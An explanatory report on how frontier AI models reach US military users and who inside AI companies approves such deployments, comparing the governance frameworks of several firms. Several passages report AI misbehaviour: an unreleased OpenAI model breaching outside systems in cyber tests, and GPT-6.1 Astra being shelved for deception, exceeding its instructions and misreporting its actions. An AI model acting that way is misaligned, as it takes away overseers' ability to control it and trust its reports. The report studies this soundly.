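# Frontier AI in defence: who approves military deployments and what alignment researchers can check

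## How armed forces came to use frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known come from American companies: Claude from Anthropic, ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, and Grok from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All four are large language models, trained on enormous collections of text. They can answer questions, summarise documents, write software and, when connected to other programs, carry out tasks step by step as agents. The companies built them for the public and for business, but American defence and intelligence agencies have also used them since 2024, and some of the models now run on classified networks.

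Most of what outsiders know about how armed forces came to use frontier models concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Much of it is public only because a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic put emails and contract terms into court files. The documents call the department both the Department of Defense and the Department of War, the name President Trump gave it by executive order in September 2025. Officially changing the name takes an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

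### What a military does with a language model

Much of the models' military work is summarising intelligence, because agencies collect far more raw material than their analysts can read. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis first among Claude's military uses, followed by modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The cyber work can include attack as well as defence. Anthropic's usage policy, the contractual rules on what a customer may do with a model, had a special version for Pentagon users that permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

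Much of the rest is office work. ChatGPT Mil, the military edition of ChatGPT, supports unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Vincent that staff can use it for repetitive chores such as filling out travel forms.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, cites that report. According to Fox News, the military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says that humans make the final decisions. "Target identification" could mean summarising what is known about a building or proposing a list of buildings to strike. A human reviewer is much more likely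 to catch a mistake in the summary than in the list.

Fully autonomous weapons, in Amodei's definition, "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Partially autonomous weapons, which Ukraine uses today, keep a person somewhere in the process. Claude on the classified networks was neither, at least as Lauren Kahn described it in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* (March 2026). Kahn, a former Pentagon official who now works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said Claude behaved more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. By her account, it sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to "effectors", the military's word for whatever produces an effect in the world, such as a weapon command, so a person had to read its output and act on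 it.

Autonomous weapons exist, but they don't have to involve a chatbot. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips. A drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link needs its software on board. Running a model on a device in the field instead of in a data centre is called edge deployment.

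The line between advising and acting is less firm than this suggests. Kahn was describing one installation at one moment, and the Pentagon has wanted agents from the start. Its 2025 contracts with the AI companies were for "agentic AI workflows", and an agent that can operate other programs is a step closer to an effector than a chatbot is. Human oversight can also weaken. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency of operators to hand too much over to a machine, and an officer who approves whatever the model proposes is in the loop only formally. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher interviewed by The Intercept, doubts the companies' promises because all four contracts list "autonomous systems" among the problems the models should help with. That seems too quick, since a supply drone or a minesweeper is also an autonomous system, though the wording certainly does not rule out weapons.

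### How a model reaches its users

The same model can reach a government user by several routes, and the route largely settles what its maker can see and change afterwards.

The simplest route is the company's ordinary commercial product, running on servers where the company's own protections are in force. These protections, together called the safety stack, consist of the model's safety training, filters, monitoring, and classifiers, which are smaller models that flag or block requests or answers that look prohibited. On this route the company can watch for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in. The protections can also frustrate government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some staff requests. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to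 loosen the restrictions for the agency's purposes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Most military use of Claude went through a partner. Palantir, a defence software company, hosted the model inside secure military networks, and its products include the Maven Smart System, a data platform that military staff use for intelligence and operations. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access through such platforms to Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's AI office, listed several routes to commercial models in 2025: the regional combatant commands and the Joint Staff could use them through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage, and the wider department could use models embedded in Maven and in the data platform Advana.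 Working through partners separates the AI company from its military users, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or enforce its usage policy there by technical means.

The most widely used route is GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Its models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's cloud security grade for sensitive but unclassified data. According to the War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (1 May 2026), more than 1.3 million people used the portal in its first five months. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the figure at almost 1.7 million by early July.

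Those numbers show how many people use the portal, but little about how much they do with it. The press release says users have created "hundreds of thousands of agents", yet in September an official with access complained that the portal offered no way to build agents or to connect a model to an inbox. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the same official pays for Claude at home and claims to do in twenty minutes there what takes four hours on a government computer. The two accounts may use "agent" differently. Either way, a registered user of GenAI.mil may be doing little more than chatting.

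Classified networks, at Impact Levels 6 and 7, are the hardest to enter. A company's staff need government security clearances, and the company itself needs approval to do classified work. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. Some companies also send staff with the model. OpenAI's contract for classified use provides for forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside the customer to set up and run the system. The Intercept found that these engineers may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

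These routes overlap. Palantir's platform is also a way onto classified networks, and the Pentagon plans to extend GenAI.mil to Levels 6 and 7, according to an official cited in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). A reader therefore learns very little from the statement that "the military uses ChatGPT" without knowing which version it uses, on whose servers, and at what level.

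### From one supplier to several

Until 2024 OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use outright. In 2025 Google dropped its own ban on surveillance and on technology whose main purpose is to injure people. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Scientific American, Anthropic became the first AI company to get the Pentagon's approvals for classified work late that year. For more than a year Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be used for such work.

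The Pentagon added AI suppliers on 14 July 2025, when its AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The contracts pay for prototypes and have the companies brief the Pentagon on what their models can do and where the technology is heading. The Pentagon can brief them in return on its missions and plans. Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil that December, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow.

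Claude never joined GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025, during talks about the platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful purposes" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. (Some versions say "any lawful use" or "all lawful uses".) Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two red lines, or uses it would not allow: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon followed with a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which lets the government exclude it. Courts have since split over whether the designation was legal, and the case was still going in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's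 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

OpenAI signed an agreement for the classified networks on the day of Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". Google and xAI followed with their own agreements, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced that it had agreements with eight companies for Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), SpaceX by then included xAI, which is how Grok came to be included. The press release calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", which is a loose use of the term, since Amazon Web Services and Oracle matter here at least as much for the data centres that run other companies' models.

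Unclassified deployment moved more slowly. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the portal on 9 February, but staff could not use it until 31 August, when it went live with Grok. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the opening the next day.

There is fairly good evidence that the military uses ChatGPT and Grok on classified networks, beyond having signed agreements for them. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reported in May that the department had already deployed OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools for military scenarios. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, that everything on Maven had moved months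 before, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael has an interest in presenting the replacements as a success, and Vincent quotes no Maven user who confirms his account. But one can discount the praise and still accept that people on Maven are working with both models. Gemini has an agreement for classified networks, but there is no comparable account of anybody using it there.

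Michael concluded from the episode, as even Anthropic's defenders might, that depending on a single model had been a mistake, because the lead in this industry changes hands every month, perhaps every week. Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one, but it also means more checking. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. Operators take longer to adjust because each model fails in its own way. Those who spent months learning where Claude goes wrong will at first look for Claude's mistakes while its successor makes different ones.

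Outside the United States, access to American models depends partly on whom the companies are willing to serve. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The Pentagon has designated some of these firms as Chinese military companies.

When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer bears on three questions that any military deployment raises. Who inside an AI company decides whether a military can use the model, and on what evidence? What can alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as intended and how to detect when they do not, find out or prevent before and after that decision? Once the model is running on a network that its maker cannot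 see into, how does anyone check that the customer is keeping to the limits?

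## Who inside an AI company approves a military deployment

Before an AI company lets an army use its model, someone at the company has to decide separately whether the model is too dangerous to release at all and whether this customer's use is acceptable. The first decision covers dangers such as the model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or deceiving the people it works for. A model can pass every test for these dangers and still help an air force target the wrong building.

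The large American AI companies have published much more about dangerous models than about customers. None of their published procedures gives alignment researchers, in that role, a vote or a veto on a military deployment.

| Company | Who judges whether the model is too dangerous | Who judges whether the customer's use is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An advisory group recommends, the chief executive decides, the board can reverse | No named body |
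| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "Anthropic", with no named body |
| Google | Unnamed "governance bodies" | Internal reviews under its AI Principles |
| Microsoft | Senior executives or their delegates | The "sensitive uses" review |
| xAI | Staff who each own a particular risk | No named body |

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the procedure for stopping a dangerous model. The April 2025 version was still in use in September 2026. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it could significantly worsen an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold when it could create a new one.

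The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change makes the earlier safety reports no longer applicable. OpenAI's examples are releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it and adding major features, and they don't include taking on a new military customer. Moving a model onto a classified network could arguably count, since some of the usual protections, such as monitoring for harmful requests, may work differently there. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, decides whether the framework applies.

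Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report. If the model has reached a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. It lists how the harm could occur, the protection against each route, and the evidence that the protection works. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and propose others.

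The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership also makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in the framework's term, "filibuster".

OpenAI's board can overrule management. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, and under the framework the board may reverse a decision. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies how attackers get around the safety training of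 language models, and its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. Kolter is probably the closest OpenAI has had to an alignment researcher with a veto, though he holds that power as a director and shares it with the rest of the committee.

All of this concerns dangerous models, and the framework considers customers mainly as possible attackers. It counts a customer's trustworthiness as a safeguard, so OpenAI may argue that a release is safe partly because it has checked who the users are and does not expect them to cause the harm in question. This approach is sensible for giving a powerful biology model to a vaccine laboratory. It helps much less with a defence ministry, where the worry is usually that a legitimate customer will want something the company ought to refuse, rather than that the customer is an impostor or a terrorist.

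OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, leaves the same gap. It defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and lists four categories of risk: offensive cyber operations, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. A conventional air strike planned with a model's help could kill more than 50 people and fit none of the four. Cyber operations are an exception, because the work a military might lawfully want from a model closely resembles what the first category is meant to prevent. The framework has no rule on military customers and refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for deployment decisions.

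OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It also says that OpenAI had stayed out of classified work until then because "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". Somebody must have since decided that they were ready, but the statement names no internal body that reviewed or approved the deal. The Safety Advisory Group may well have seen it. The promise to have cleared alignment researchers "in the loop" applies after signing.

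The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was preparing another version of the framework. An unreleased model had got into outside systems during internal cyber tests.

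In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it still linked to the 2025 text. No replacement appeared among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November. This matters particularly for military customers, because a cyber command would want a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

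### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, alignment tests stopped an OpenAI release. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, but dropped the plan after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

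OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested how it reported its own actions.

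Under the *Preparedness Framework*, one way to argue that the safeguards are good enough for a model that has reached the High or Critical level is to show that the model has few signs of misaligned behaviour such as deception or scheming. Failing tests for such behaviour would undermine that argument, even though deception is not one of the capabilities the framework tracks. It is not clear from the public accounts whether GPT-6.1 Astra's case formally went through the Safety Advisory Group, but management would have made the final decision either way.

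The episode is good evidence that alignment researchers can affect what OpenAI sells. Scrapping a flagship model weeks before its release is expensive, and the reason OpenAI gave came straight from their tests. The faults would also matter to a military customer, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a poor account of what it did is even worse in a military headquarters than in a software company.

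But the decision concerned a general release and did not involve any particular customer's purpose. OpenAI would presumably not sell the Pentagon a model it had just judged unfit for everybody else, since the *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model deployed outside the company. This is an inference from the rules, because the public accounts do not mention a military version of GPT-6.1 Astra. The case also does not show whether the same researchers could stop a well-behaved model from being put to a use they thought wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places alignment testing when staff first use a model inside the company, and there may be no particular customer to consider by then.

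### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the counterpart to OpenAI's framework, covers catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues comment on it. The company produces extra analyses when a model is significantly more capable than those already covered. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The officer is responsible for the whole Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, took the post in October 2024.

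Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust hear about the decision afterwards. The Trust is a group of outside trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect directors to the board. Both bodies must explicitly approve the decision only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that competitors' models already impose similar risks. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The policy gives the Trust no say over particular customers.

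Anthropic's earlier policy would have constrained the company more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second part alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That argument is serious, but the change leaves a decision that used to follow from a rule to the judgement of two people.

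Anthropic's current policy comes closer to covering military contracts than anything in OpenAI's. It requires the officer to review major contracts, such as "deployment partnerships", for consistency with the policy. That would seem to include a Pentagon agreement or an arrangement to run Claude through Palantir. But the policy is about catastrophic risk, so the officer would have clear grounds to object only if the terms removed something like its protections against biological weapons. Anthropic leaves other concerns, such as bulk analysis of Americans' location data, to its Usage Policy.

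The policy may not fully cover the military models. Risk Reports must cover all "publicly deployed" models and the riskier of those that Anthropic uses internally. Read literally, this excludes Claude Gov, which is offered only to national security customers. Anthropic may interpret the requirement more broadly, and it can include other models voluntarily. The company expects sabotage by misaligned models to be a problem first inside AI companies and only "down the line" in government. That order is reasonable if the government mostly uses Claude as a chatbot whose answers a person reads, but less reasonable once the Pentagon has the agents it has been asking for.

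Exceptions to the Usage Policy cover the other half of the question, whether a government's use is acceptable. Anthropic first published rules for these exceptions in June 2024. It may tailor a contract's restrictions to an agency's mission and legal authority if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. The original example was foreign intelligence analysis. At that time Anthropic kept its bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. Not all of the bans lasted, since the Pentagon later received permission for offensive cyber operations.

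Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has published a standard for saying yes or no to a government, but the standard is flexible and does not say who applies it. Dario Amodei announced in his own name the decision to keep two red lines and risk losing the Pentagon as a customer, and no published rule shows whether he needed anyone's agreement.

Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it trains Claude to have, is a guide for the model's conduct and contains no procedure for approving a customer. The version published in January 2026 is written for the company's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says in it that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution, and that it will keep working out how to make sure those are safe, but does not list them. Claude Gov is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic has not made public how much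 of the constitution it used in training that model. The document therefore may not describe how Claude behaves on a classified network.

### Google

Google's case is almost the reverse of OpenAI's. Little about Google's procedure is public, but in one reported instance it changed a military decision.

From 2018, Google's AI Principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. The version in force since February 2025 has no such list. Google now promises to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to use human oversight and due diligence in line with international law and human rights. An internal reviewer who could once cite the rule against weapons now has to win an argument about risks and benefits against colleagues who are pursuing a contract.

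Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has a separate procedure for dangerous models, the Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version requires "the appropriate corporate governance body" to accept the safety case before a model that has reached a critical capability level becomes generally available. It does not specify which body that is.

Early in 2026 Google entered the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a Pentagon contest with $100 million in prizes for software that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. According to The Next Web, the software would turn a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones. The Pentagon wanted an interface that would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such systems, in a passage quoted in SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*.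 Google's proposal was among those selected to go forward.

On 11 February, a few weeks after its submission, Google told the government that it was withdrawing from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. It officially cited a lack of resources. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), which broke the story on 28 April, draws on internal records and people briefed on the matter. According to the records, the decision followed an ethics review.

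Google withdrew after an ethics review, but the review may not have been the cause, since a company can hold a review and then withdraw over staffing. The ethical explanation is more likely, because the reviewers were involved and it would be strange for a firm of Google's size to run short of engineers just after its proposal had succeeded. If that explanation is right, the review is the clearest known example of an AI company's internal process stopping a particular military use. It took place a year after Google dropped its weapons pledge, so the reviewers evidently did not need a ban to cite.

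It is not public who they were or whether any of them worked on alignment. Pressure from staff may have contributed. SlashGear reports that the withdrawal followed an open letter by hundreds of Google's AI researchers. But Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* describes a letter with more than 600 signatures that reached the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, only in late April, so that letter cannot have caused a decision taken in February.

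That letter urged Pichai to reject a different agreement, the one that put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google signed anyway. The two decisions can be reconciled. A drone-swarm interface is a weapon component with one evident purpose, while a general model on a network has many uses, most of them routine. Reviewers can assess the first kind of project, but the second is much harder to assess because the uses that would trouble them come later and the customer chooses them. Under the classified agreement, Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

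Google's staff had more success in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse. Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic entered the same drone-swarm contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over the company's red lines. Entering was not necessarily hypocritical, because Anthropic's red line was against fully autonomous weapons, and a system that takes spoken orders from a commander keeps a person involved in some sense. Even so, a company's public stance is a poor guide to what its internal reviewers will approve. Anthropic was then famous for refusing the Pentagon, yet it was willing to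 build something that Google, which was about to accept the Pentagon's terms, appears to have turned down on ethical grounds.

### Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft has the clearest written mandate for judging how AI systems will be used. Its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook published in 2022, requires staff to report a planned system for "sensitive uses" review if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Any system that helps to select targets would meet the injury test, and most surveillance systems would meet the human rights test. Office work on a military contract might meet none of the three, which is appropriate if the review is meant to judge how a system is used.

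Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central policy team, runs the review and can impose requirements beyond the company's ordinary standard. It had received more than 900 cases by the end of 2023, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024). Some reviews end in refusal. Microsoft says it turned down a California police force that wanted real-time facial recognition for its officers' cameras.

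Comparable accounts of military cases are hard to find. Microsoft said in 2018 that it intended to supply the American military with its best technology, so its reviewers assess particular systems rather than whether to work with the Pentagon at all. Microsoft's cloud services also carry other companies' models, and it is unclear how closely its reviewers examine what customers do with them. Microsoft has a separate framework, dating from February 2025, for the dangers of its own most capable models, under which executives or their delegates make the final decision.

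Little is publicly known about how xAI approves military deployments. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control, sets thresholds on a few benchmarks, and provides for staff "risk owners", each responsible for a particular risk. It doesn't describe a committee that reviews customers. No public document identifies who at xAI or SpaceX reviewed the agreement that put Grok on classified networks. There may be a careful process that outsiders don't know about, or there may be none.

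### What researchers can do without a vote

In all these companies, alignment researchers supply much of the evidence on which others decide. They design and run the tests, and write or review the reports. Some may also sit on the bodies involved. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, almost certainly needs people with that knowledge, though it can only advise. As the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows, evidence can be enough when the results are bad and management takes them seriously.

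Employees also have some rights to be informed and to object. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and may report suspected breaches of the framework. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. It also accepts anonymous reports of non-compliance, which can go to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and its board receives a quarterly account of the non-compliance reports. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

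A classified deployment weakens such rights. OpenAI's summaries have limits for highly sensitive information. An Anthropic researcher can report a breach only if she knows about it, and without a security clearance she may not be allowed to know what the model is doing. Disclosing classified work to the public could be a crime even if her employment contract permits it.

There is a fairly strong case for letting the researchers veto the release of a model they judge dangerous. They understand the evidence best, and the executives who now decide are also responsible for the revenue that a delay would cost. The usual objection is that somebody has to be accountable for the company as a whole, and that a small group able to block every release would eventually use that power badly. A reasonable compromise is to give the veto to the board's safety committee, as OpenAI does, provided that the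 committee hears from the researchers directly. The case for letting researchers veto military uses is weaker, because knowing how a model fails does not make someone a good judge of the laws of war or of what an intelligence agency may collect. That decision needs lawyers, people with military experience, and someone who can tell them how often the model will be wrong. Of these companies, only Microsoft has published a procedure that would reliably bring them together before a contract is signed.

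## What it means to have alignment researchers in the loop

OpenAI has made the most specific public promise about alignment researchers in a military deployment. On 28 February 2026, the day after it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, OpenAI wrote that its engineers would help the government "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It presented this as one of four protections for its red lines, along with the contract, the company's control of the safety stack, and a rule that the models run only in the cloud.

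In debates about autonomous weapons, a person "in the loop" has to act before the weapon fires. In everyday office use, the phrase can mean only that someone is kept informed. OpenAI did not say which meaning it intended. It came closest in the questions and answers below the announcement, where it wrote that the researchers would "help improve systems over time". That work is useful, but a researcher can do it without being able to stop anything.

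### From being informed to holding a veto

A researcher could have any of six powers over a military deployment, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What the researcher could do | Public evidence that alignment researchers have it |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn what the military is doing with the model | OpenAI promises at least this to some cleared researchers |
| Being consulted | Give an opinion before others decide | Likely at OpenAI and Anthropic, but no published rule requires it |
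| Designing safeguards | Build and test the model's safety training, classifiers and monitoring | OpenAI promises it; Anthropic's researchers do it for its models in general |
| Reviewing flagged use | Examine suspicious requests and judge what is going on | None |
| Signing off | Hold up a deployment until satisfied | None |
| Holding a veto | Stop a use at any time, even one that managers have approved | None |

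Sign-off happens once, before deployment, but researchers with a veto can still use it months later, when the customer thinks of a new use. For a general-purpose model, a veto is much more useful than sign-off because most of the uses that might trouble a researcher come after launch.

OpenAI's job advertisements suggest that people other than alignment researchers do most of the judging of military uses. OpenAI for Government, the division that wins and delivers government contracts, has a "significant role" in evaluating high-risk military and intelligence uses, according to the advertisement for a *Human Rights & Responsible Deployment Lead (National Security)*. The person hired would develop criteria for these decisions and support the leaders who make them. One aim was to reduce "reliance on ad hoc or case-by-case judgments", so OpenAI had presumably been relying on them. It is odd to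 put someone whose job includes finding some uses unacceptable in a division with contracts to deliver, though the division does hear about proposed uses early.

OpenAI's product policy team writes and enforces the company's usage rules, reviews high-risk uses, and prepares briefs for the people who decide. *Product Policy*, OpenAI's advertisement for a national security post on that team, lists eligibility for a clearance only as a bonus, so the person who writes the brief on a sensitive military use might not be allowed to see the classified details. The advertisement also mentions "required safety, risk, and governance processes" for national security deployments, which is the best public evidence that OpenAI has such processes. A product manager on a different team, Integrity, works out the criteria for when a government deployment is ready, according to OpenAI's job description, *Product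 Manager, Sensitive Deployments*.

The forward-deployed engineers work closest to the military users and need an active top-secret clearance. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* lists duties that are almost entirely about delivering working software. The engineers should spot risks early and "adjust without slowing down", and they pass what they learn in the field back to the research and product teams. OpenAI's *Strategic Delivery Lead, DoW CDAO* lists researchers alongside these engineers among the teams whose work the lead has to deliver on time for contractual milestones. These may not be alignment researchers, but a researcher can evidently be part of a Pentagon project to make the product work rather than to check whether it should be used.

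Safety staff have a stronger position in one area, cyber testing. The government has begun its own classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyber operations, and OpenAI's technical leaders in safety and security will "often own" the design and interpretation of those tests, according to OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*. Interpreting the results gives them real power, even though somebody else decides how to respond.

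On this evidence OpenAI's alignment researchers can design safeguards. No public document gives them any stronger power, though the full contract might. A February 2026 amendment obtained by The Intercept has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. OpenAI has not said how many alignment researchers are cleared, whom they report to, or whether any of them may stop a use. According to a CNBC report cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, Altman told staff in March that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, an arrangement that is hard to reconcile with a researcher's veto.

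Anthropic's researchers are in a similar position, but without the promise. According to an Anthropic research advertisement, they examine new models for worrying behaviour before release. Anthropic says its public-sector engineers "collaborate closely with research" on models for government, and an advertisement from its security team mentions cleared personnel and classified contracts. None of this gives alignment researchers a role in reviewing how the military used Claude Gov, and because Anthropic could not see that use directly, they may have had little to review.

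Google's researchers have less control, because Google has no right to veto the Pentagon's lawful operational decisions and so cannot give one to an employee. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, citing The Information, reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. A Google researcher might therefore design a filter that a colleague later has to loosen. A policy team runs Microsoft's "sensitive uses" review, which has no published role for alignment researchers specifically. Nothing is public about xAI's arrangements, including whether any alignment researcher works on its Pentagon deployment.

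### What the 2025 contracts ask of company staff

Under the four prototype contracts of July 2025, engineers and policy experts from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The companies also brief officials on their models and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. According to The Intercept, Google has the extra duties of giving seminars on "responsible AI" and briefings on how America's adversaries use AI.

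The Pentagon may give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", or sets of test questions that resemble real military work, along with briefings on missions and threats. An alignment researcher would probably value these datasets more than anything else in the contracts. A model's score on a public test is a poor guide to how often it will misread an intelligence report, and outsiders rarely have realistic reports to test it on. But the contracts present the exchange mainly as a way to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so the data may be used to make a model more useful to the military as well as to find its faults.

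The companies must also carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict what could go wrong with the next generation of their own models. The reason given in the contracts is that the companies have the clearest view of what is coming and can help the Pentagon avoid surprises.

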